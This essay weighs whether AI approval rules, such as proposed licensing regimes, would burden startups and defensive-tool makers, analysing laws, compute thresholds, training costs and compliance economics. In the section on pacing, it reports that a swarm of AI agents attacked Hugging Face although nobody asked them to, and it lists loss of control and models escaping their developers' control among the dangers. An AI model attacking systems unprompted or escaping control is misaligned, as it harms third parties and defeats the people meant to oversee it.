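# Would strict AI approval rules slow startups and the defensive tools they build?

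## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An AI approval requirement forbids a developer from training, using or releasing a model until an authority, or a tester it has authorised, has cleared the model. Governments have long required such approval for new aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They have mostly not required it for AI models, though that may soon change in the United States. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators want the government to have the power to block unsafe models. In late November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed letting the government stop both commercial releases and internal training, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

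Critics argue that waiting for approval takes time and money, and that small firms have little of either. Some of those firms make products that protect other people from AI-enabled attacks, so rules meant to reduce harm could also weaken defences against those attacks.

### Approval, transparency and liability

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a licensing system in which companies must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before they may proceed. Companies would need approval at three points: training a model, releasing its weights (the trained numbers that make it work), and offering access through an API (the connection over which customers send requests to a model on the developer's own computers). The paper's precedents differ in how often a regulator must give approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's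 design and then its production. A nuclear developer needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a drug from the laboratory through human trials and continues to monitor it after it goes on sale. "Approval" can therefore mean a single check before launch or years of supervision, and the burden on the firm varies accordingly.

A transparency requirement is lighter than an approval rule. The developer must publish or report information such as its safety procedures, test results or serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to launch. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws of this kind. Complying with them takes staff time, but the firm still decides when to launch.

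Under liability, a firm can release its product without prior approval, and a court makes it pay if the product does harm. Regulators can likewise let a firm release a product without approval and fine it for breaking a safety standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes penalties, which punish non-compliance after it happens, from licences, which are meant to prevent it.

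In practice the categories blur. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licence. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government's later conduct produced licensing anyway, because developers that have watched a rival lose its models to an export order are unlikely to feel free to refuse review. As of October, the administration had not published the review framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that large companies had read the framework by then, but open-source developers mostly had not. For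 a startup, an informal system like this amounts to an approval requirement if no developer will in practice release a model without official approval.

### Frontier models, startups and defensive tools

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. The Center for American Progress notes that the benchmark moves over time. Today, frontier models come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with other American and Chinese developers behind them. Anderljung and colleagues use the term only for highly capable general models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. They exclude narrow models, even hazardous ones, which they would cover with more targeted rules. That exclusion matters to small firms because many defensive products are narrow. However, a general model still counts if someone could adapt it to do severe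 damage in a single field.

A startup is a young, small company that depends on investors' money until its sales can support it. It pays salaries while it waits for approval, so a delay that a large company could easily withstand can use up a good part of its cash.

A defensive tool is a product that prevents, detects or repairs harm. In cybersecurity, some tools search software for security holes so that its maintainers can patch them. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. A deepfake detector estimates whether a video or voice is machine-made, which helps banks that take instructions by telephone.

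Some of these tools, such as those that find software flaws, are dual-use, meaning that attackers can use them too. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated flaw-finding could favour defence if defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Their biological example is an assistant that can help design new vaccines but, without safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine-induced immunity. A deepfake detector is harder to misuse, though a forger can still use one to check a fake. A regulator therefore has more reason to delay the model behind a flaw finder than the model behind a deepfake detector.

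### Three ways to depend on a model

A small firm that trains its own model is directly subject to a rule on training if the model is large or dangerous enough for the rule to cover it.

A small firm can build a tool for a particular job by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rule on releasing weights would apply to whoever publishes the model, and the small firm would have fewer new models to build on. Copies it has already downloaded would still work.

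A startup can also be an API customer, building its product on another company's model and paying for each use. An approval rule would then bind the supplier, and the startup would have to wait for the supplier's next model to be approved. The wait need not be ruinous, because the supplier's current model normally stays available in the meantime, so the startup loses only the difference between the two. The loss is far greater if an authority withdraws a model already in service, as happened in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to shut down two models for 18 days. One customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court over the order, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

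Many firms will mix the three, for instance by running their own small detector and sending only the hard cases to a frontier model.

### The case against approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The policy analyst Daniel Castro argued against such a requirement in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*.

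Castro's first objection is that approval would take too long. Developing a model often takes months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Delay, uncertainty and compliance costs would discourage experimentation. The next objection is that approval would become political. Once a release depends on permission, officials can delay or reshape it for reasons unrelated to safety, and companies start to compete on how well they handle regulators. Meanwhile, developers abroad would keep publishing open-weight models, so the rules would burden American firms while a determined attacker would find similar capabilities elsewhere.

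Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines, arguing that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally deals with fraud or defamation after publication and does not require permission beforehand. Castro sees the real weakness as the insecure and unpatched code in critical systems, which attackers exploited long before frontier AI. Castro proposes repairing those systems and giving more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers.

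The aircraft figure shows how slow a review can become, but it is a poor guide to how long an AI review would take. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer, the reported government go-ahead for a broad launch came about twelve days after the limited preview, according to dates from the Center for American Progress. Castro does not estimate the delay or the cost for AI, and never mentions startups in the essay.

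In the Association for Competitive Technology's *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the association's president, Morgan Reed, called drug-style review "especially harmful" for startups and small businesses that build tools on top of other companies' models. The association represents such firms and gave no figures. It said that even a voluntary scheme could shut them out if they had to participate to win government contracts or to become "trusted partners" with early access.

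In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restricting closed models would hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can strip the safety training from open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only a few months. They also have reason to avoid closed models, because the developer's staff watch for abuse and cut them off. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it.

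Part of this worry dates from 2023, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licence requirement, and that falling training costs would soon make capable developers too numerous to police. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They argued that licensing would work for a few years at most, and that in the meantime it would concentrate the market in a handful of companies. Thousands of products built on one model would then share its security flaws.

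In the scenario behind this worry, a five-person company sells a tool that finds software flaws using the best model it can rent. A new model that can find flaws the old one missed goes into review. A big security vendor gets early access as a trusted partner, but the five-person company does not. Its product falls behind, its customers leave, and the software it used to check goes unchecked, while attackers use open-weight models that no reviewer delayed.

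### The case for approval

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons in 2023 for treating frontier models differently from ordinary software. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. This third reason best explains why someone might prefer a licence to a fine, since a fine cannot retrieve copied weights. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development as well as release because thieves can take a model before launch and the developer may already be using it internally.

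They wrote that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities and might have been excessive for the models of the day. They also conceded to critics that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that it can burden safety research, worsening the problem it was meant to solve. They wanted governments to limit the burden on developers with fewer resources, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

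Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the time for caution about licensing had passed. Anthropic had backed transparency laws while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because it thought detailed rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. That judgment changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei now wanted independent testing for a few specified dangers and a government power to block release. He took as his template the FAA, the same agency whose slowness Castro offers as a warning.

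By the autumn, Amodei was asking for slower progress as well as testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers learn to make them reliably safe. The break-in came after Saxe had written, on 1 July, that the sky was not falling. Saxe's argument was about human attackers, so the break-in doesn't refute it but does add a danger it leaves out.

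Anthropic sells frontier models, and Narayanan and Kapoor had described lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to read the details of Amodei's proposals closely, but it doesn't settle whether the dangers are real.

The two camps are closer on defence than they sound. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are themselves likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. For products built with AI, such as medicines, he worries more about slow regulators than lax ones, and he wants quicker approvals partly for biodefence. A vaccine startup could therefore expect sympathy from both sides over its own product. They disagree about whether the AI model it uses should need approval too.

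Rasser makes a different argument for a formal process. The June shutdown happened without any approval law, through an emergency export order whose technical basis the government did not explain. If the alternative is sudden intervention like that, a small firm may prefer a review with published standards and proportionate remedies. A fair test of the worry would compare approval rules with what governments do without them, which may still include intervening.

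### Four links

For the worry to hold in full, four things have to be true:

1. The rule reaches small firms, either directly or through the companies that supply their models.
2. It costs them more, relative to their size, than it costs large firms.
3. That cost delays defensive products or ends them.
4. The loss to defence outweighs whatever attackers lose because the rule holds them back too.

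The worry fails if any step in the argument is false. The rules might cover only a few giant developers, and regulators might approve their models so fast that customers hardly notice. Or the supplier might pay for all the testing and then release the model to every customer on the same day, in which case the burden is real but has little to do with a startup's size. A startup that trains its own small deepfake detector may never need a frontier model. If attackers rely on the same closed models as defenders, a delay holds up both.

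The fourth link depends most on timing. Defenders can still get a capability first if a review delays a closed model for less time than open-weight developers need to match it, but a longer delay may let attackers get it before defenders do.

Each link in the argument sounds plausible on its own, so it is easy to overestimate the chance that they all hold. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the full chain would have about a 24% chance. Even if one of the links fails, some complaints about approval rules could still be valid. A rule that burdened small firms without affecting defensive products would still be bad for competition. A rule that delayed some defensive products but held attackers back even more would hurt the firms and their customers, though it could still leave the public safer.

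## Which small firms would an approval rule reach?

Very few small firms train models large enough for a frontier-AI law to cover them. The laws that American states and the European Union have passed so far don't require permission to release a general-purpose model, and approval rules exist mainly in proposals. The most detailed proposal, from Anthropic, would exempt any developer without very large AI revenue or research spending. The direct risk to startups comes from a rule based on computing power alone, regardless of the firm's size.

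### What the laws require now

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a general-purpose model above a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers above the compute threshold with revenue of $500 million or less only have to publish a high-level report when they release a model. The law sets no particular standard for any of these documents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

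SB 53 probably does not cover a startup that adapts a very large open-weight model. Under the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two figures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may go further, as its governor promised next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

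The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. It can launch the model without approval, although the Commission can restrict or recall it later.

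Many more startups could cross the Act's other threshold. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. That is paperwork, not permission. The guidelines also leave out models that do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, so a deepfake detector would probably escape too. (The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which depend on what a product does.)

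In Europe, a firm that adapts another company's model takes on the original developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose a security startup downloads a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). If the startup then trains the model on another billion tokens of security data, it uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. It would have to use 5,000 times as much computing before the duties applied.

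The voluntary federal review under the US executive order of 2 June can take up to 30 days before a model's release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order disclaims mandatory licensing, so no small firm formally needs approval under it, though large developers may feel pressure to take part.

### What the proposals would add

Amodei's June plan for outside testing would apply to every model above a compute threshold. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

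Under the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the plan, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the criteria cover only a small number of developers.

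Covered developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and publish a risk report at least every six months. The framework includes several ways to stop a dangerous model, such as fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation, and limits on models already in use. Most of these work as a veto, so the developer can go ahead unless the government acts. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore not hold up a release through delay alone, whereas it could under an approval requirement. Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests something closer to approval than the framework's text does.

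Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make the veto hard to use. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court.

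Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. "Users" would presumably include startups that build on the model, so their losses would count against a shutdown. Hashim objects to this provision because it makes dangerous models harder to stop. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. That would keep compliance costs down for any small firm the bill did reach, but make the audits less useful.

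The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Hashim considers it stronger on both points because it would include standards or licences for evaluators and make dangerous models easier to block. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise parts of its own draft.

In November, Amodei set out principles for a law that would also slow development. He suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even a developer that passed every test would have to wait. The delay would directly affect companies that build successive frontier models, which almost no startup does. Customers might not notice at first if the developer could sell the new model during the wait, but the model after it would arrive later.

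Legislation on this is less advanced. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in October that some of the company's ideas on pacing were so new that it was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### Is 10^25 too low?

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, thinks the draft bill's compute threshold would catch the wrong companies. In a post on 17 October, he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post. On 30 November, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the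 costs more easily than small ones. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The hundredfold gap doesn't by itself show that the rule would cover startups. Under the June framework, a startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earned $20 million a year would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Cimino described the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If Congress passes a bill with both the compute threshold and the revenue and spending test, Sacks's objection is much weaker for small firms. If the revenue and spending test is removed during drafting or negotiation, Sacks is right, and the omission would matter more to startups than whether the threshold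 is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The rule could eventually reach more firms. As AI spreads through ordinary software, more companies will earn $500 million a year from it, and some will train large models. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, so inflation alone would not bring them in. The spending test could also cover a young laboratory with no sales, if investors had given it enough money to spend $1 billion a year on research. These companies may have reasonable complaints about the burden, but they aren't the five-person security firms that the original worry was about.

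Cimino's reply addressed four criticisms: preemption of state law, the power to block models, risk thresholds, and updates. The risk thresholds were the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model, so the reply was not an answer to Sacks's point about computing power. There is a better answer in the framework, where Anthropic expects that developers may need less computing power to train a dangerous model in future, and a threshold set at today's frontier would miss those models.

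*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to leave the matter to product liability. But liability law doesn't ordinarily exempt a firm for using little computing power, so a tiny company could face a damages claim that a large one could easily pay. Liability is therefore an odd remedy if the main concern is the burden on small firms.

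### What it costs to cross a threshold

Training costs show which companies could cross a threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one chip does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, costs about $14 million. It would take about ten weeks on 4,000 chips. At the same prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion.

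| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Cost of the training run | Size test | Permission needed to launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | about $140,000 | None | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | about $14 million | None | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 FLOP | about $14 million | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | No, but the government could block the model |
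| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | about $140 million | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties only | No |

These figures cover only the computing for one successful run. Staff, data, earlier experiments and failed runs cost extra, so a company with only $14 million could not realistically train such a model.

Newer chips cost more to rent, which offsets part of the savings from their speed. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 at the same precision. If it rented for $4 an hour and ran at the same 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double the speed again and cut the cost to about $6 million, if the developer could keep the chips equally busy and the model's quality didn't drop. Rental prices vary widely, so any of these estimates could easily be off by half.

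Inflection AI had only about 70 employees when it announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with roughly 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 Nvidia chips, but it had raised more than $1 billion. A company with few staff can still have plenty of money for lawyers and testers, so headcount is a poor guide to who needs an exemption.

A fixed computing threshold covers more firms each year as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $14 million today would cost $7 million in two years and $3.5 million in four. Many more startups could then afford to train a model that the law covers.

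The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023, and by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, and at that pace the total would now be over 60. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The number of companies is much smaller because a single developer often trains several of these models.

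Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a dangerous model may slip under the threshold if developers can get the same ability from less computing. Such methods produced the 44-fold fall in the computing needed to train an image classifier, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited against licensing. A regulator with a fixed threshold could therefore supervise harmless models from ordinary startups while missing a dangerous one.

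### Could the threshold move?

Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. This would answer Sacks's complaint, since a startup using a hundredth of the largest run's compute would stay exempt however cheap computing became. But developers often keep their training figures secret, so a startup might not know where the threshold was. A model that could help someone make a bioweapon would also become exempt once a rival trained a much bigger one, though it would be just as dangerous as before.

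A revenue test is easier to apply because companies already keep accounts. It protects small firms well, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A laboratory that gives away its model's weights may earn almost nothing, even though anyone can misuse the model. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover some of these laboratories. The tests also treat subsidiaries differently. California counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own, so a small laboratory controlled by a large corporation can lose its exemption from the heavier duties.

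*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other possible measures, including scores on standard tests, the number of users and how customers use a model. Test scores come closest to measuring the danger itself, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies. If every startup had to pay for a full examination to show that it was exempt, the exemption would do little good. A cheap screening test could solve this, with full examinations only for models that scored high on it.

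California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. But the department only advises, and the legislature would have to change the law, so a startup just above an outdated threshold could wait a long time for relief.

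For small firms, the best design is probably a compute threshold combined with a revenue or spending test, reviewed yearly by an agency that can change the figures itself. A low compute threshold does little harm to startups if the revenue or spending test is sound. Letting the regulator apply the rule to a small developer whose model showed a specific, serious danger would still be sensible, because otherwise the rule would exempt the sort of company least able to afford good security.

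### Exempt firms that still have to wait

A startup exempt from a law's duties would still have to wait for its supplier's model to be approved. A 30-day review of a new OpenAI or Anthropic model would delay access to it for every API customer, whatever the customer's revenue.

In June, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers a day after the Commerce Department told it to cut off only foreign nationals, the Miami Herald reports. American startups with only American staff lost access too, and an exemption for small developers would not have helped them.

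Some defensive startups could also face duties under Anthropic's framework. A firm that hunts for software flaws may want a version of a model with weaker safeguards, because the ordinary version might refuse to write an attack even to test a customer's defences. The framework would require any outside party with such privileged access to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of that access. The provision sets no minimum revenue, so even a five-person company could have to meet it. The requirement is reasonable, since a thief who broke into the startup might get the less protected model. But it would apply to small firms because they build defensive tools, and the cost would depend on how much security the regulator demanded.

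## Why might the same rule cost a small firm more than a large one?

The approval rules in the current proposals would not cover most startups, but a rule without a revenue or spending test could. Suppose such a rule requires a 12-person security company to get permission before selling a model it has trained. The company spends $400,000 a month and has $7.2 million in the bank, enough for 18 months. Its application costs $250,000 in testing and legal fees, and the regulator takes 90 days to answer.

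Over those 90 days the company spends $1.2 million on salaries, computing and rent. The $250,000 application brings the total to $1.45 million, a fifth of its cash, before it has sold anything. It then has about 14 months to find customers or new investors, instead of 18. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue pays the same $250,000, which is 0.005% of its revenue. These figures are illustrative, but even large changes to them would not close the gap.

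### The filing and the wait

The application costs both companies roughly the same because the tests examine the model, not the company. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, give the example of checking whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen. Developers still rely heavily on human experts for this, whom a large firm could afford but a smaller one might not. A large developer would probably spend more in total because it has more models to test and more users to monitor, but its costs wouldn't rise in proportion to its revenue.

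For the 12-person company, the wait costs almost five times as much as the application. The loss is smaller than $1.2 million if the engineers can use the time to improve the next version, and larger if a rival signs up the customers in the meantime. A large company could lose far more money over the same 90 days, about $250 million in sales if its new product would have earned $1 billion a year. But it can still pay salaries with revenue from its other products, and it can borrow.

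A small company should therefore worry more about the length of the review than about the fee. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 federal report on environmental impact statements, which American agencies prepare before major projects. The statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each and took an average of 1,675 days. If a model review took that long, the 12-person company would run out of money more than three years before it got an answer.

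Patents offer some evidence of how waiting affects startups. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are slower than others, so similar startups wait for different lengths of time by chance. *Quick or Broad Patents* (Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj, 2021) found that delays reduced a startup's growth in jobs and sales, chances of survival, access to outside capital and later innovation. *The Bright Side of Patents* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2016) found that delay slowed growth even when the office eventually granted the patent.

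A startup can sell its product while its patent application is pending, so a rule that forbids sales until a model is approved could do more damage than these studies found. But a late patent also delays a startup's right to exclude competitors, which a model approval wouldn't provide. The studies are good evidence that delay hurts young firms, but they don't measure how much a 90-day model review would hurt them.

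### What investors would pay

Uncertainty about approval can make it more expensive for a startup to raise money, even before it files an application. Suppose an investor thinks the 12-person company would be worth $40 million if it could launch today, but nothing without approval. If the investor puts the chance of approval at 70%, the value falls to $28 million. An investor who wants a 30% annual return would take off roughly another 6% for the 90-day wait, leaving about $26 million. To raise $5 million, the founders would have to sell 19% of the company instead of 12.5%, and they would not get the extra share back if the regulator later approved the product.

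If each model has a 70% chance of approval, a large developer with ten models in review can expect about seven approvals and plan around the failures, but a startup with only one model has a 30% chance of getting no approval at all. Some investors would put their money elsewhere because of that risk, and statistics on compliance costs don't include companies that never got funded.

The 70% is a guess, and a worse one for a firm that hasn't seen the regulator's criteria. Most open-source developers reportedly hadn't seen the criteria for the federal review framework in October. Published standards and a firm deadline would help small firms more than large ones here.

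Approval could also help a small firm raise money. Farre-Mensa and colleagues think patents help startups grow partly by making it easier for them to raise capital. A bank that has never heard of the 12-person company might likewise trust its product more if a government tester had examined it. The benefit would be worthwhile if the review were quick and predictable, but it seems unlikely to make up for a long one.

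### Why a large firm might welcome the rule

Large companies sometimes have a commercial reason to support rules that cost them money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the competitors' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market. It can profit even if every competitor stays in business, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

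The strategy pays only under certain conditions. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, their model implies that the price rises by:

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r)]

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is s. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by d% and rivals expand their output by r%. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

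Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, d is 1 and r is 2. A rule that adds a dollar per unit to rivals' costs raises the price by 44 cents, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 44 cents per unit to its own costs. If customers are more willing to leave and d is 4, the price rises by only 17 cents. An AI developer would therefore gain less from a rule if its customers could easily switch to open-weight models that the rule didn't cover.

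A filing fee doesn't quite fit this model, because it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. A fixed cost can still protect a dominant firm by keeping new competitors out. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984), a firm deciding whether to enter a market considers its average cost, which includes the fee.

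Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger, writing in ProMarket, predict that large firms will lobby for tougher rules when the rules mainly raise fixed costs, and that firms of all sizes will resist a cost that rises with every unit sold, such as a cigarette tax. They looked for firms' positions in lobbying reports, and expected large and small firms to disagree most over rules that require things like expensive monitoring or dedicated testing laboratories. An approval rule for AI models would be similar. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* applies the same reasoning to technology companies that call for AI regulation, and David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's bill also relies on this reasoning.

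A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is bad. In 1984, Salop and colleagues found little decisive evidence that companies' interest in raising rivals' costs was the sole explanation for safety or environmental laws, and they noted that a rule can benefit both consumers and established producers. They suggested asking whether a rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to be profitable, since this motive doesn't explain the rule if it couldn't.

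Anthropic's June framework would do little to hurt startups, because its revenue and spending test would exempt them from the filing. Without that exemption, it would be much more reasonable to suspect that the framework was meant to hurt them.

### If the company rents its model

Now suppose the 12-person company builds its product on the $5 billion developer's model through an API. The developer files the application and pays the $250,000. If it passed on the whole cost in proportion to each customer's spending, a company paying $50,000 a month for the model would pay about $30 more a year.

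The company can keep selling its product with the old model during the 90 days, so its payroll is an ordinary business expense, not a cost of the rule. Competitors that rent the same model also have to wait, so the company doesn't fall behind them, but it can fall behind attackers, large vendors with early access, and competitors outside the rule, such as a foreign company using a model that nobody has to review.

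The exception is a startup founded to use an ability that only the new model has. It would have nothing to sell until approval came through, and the wait would use up its cash just as it would for a startup that had trained the model itself.

### What compliance costs American firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms don't spend the largest share of their money on compliance, which they would be expected to do if fixed costs dominated. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was 1.34% by a narrow definition and 3.33% by a broad one that included tax work.

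The share of the wage bill that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms of around that size, the share was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was still about 25% higher than the smallest firms'. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

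The fall above 500 employees is what we would expect if compliance has fixed costs. Larger firms hire specialists who handle compliance for the whole company, and the specialists' share of compliance work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. The rise below 500 seems to come from exemptions, because many rules are lighter for small businesses or don't apply to them. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that it came from inspectors paying less attention to small firms.

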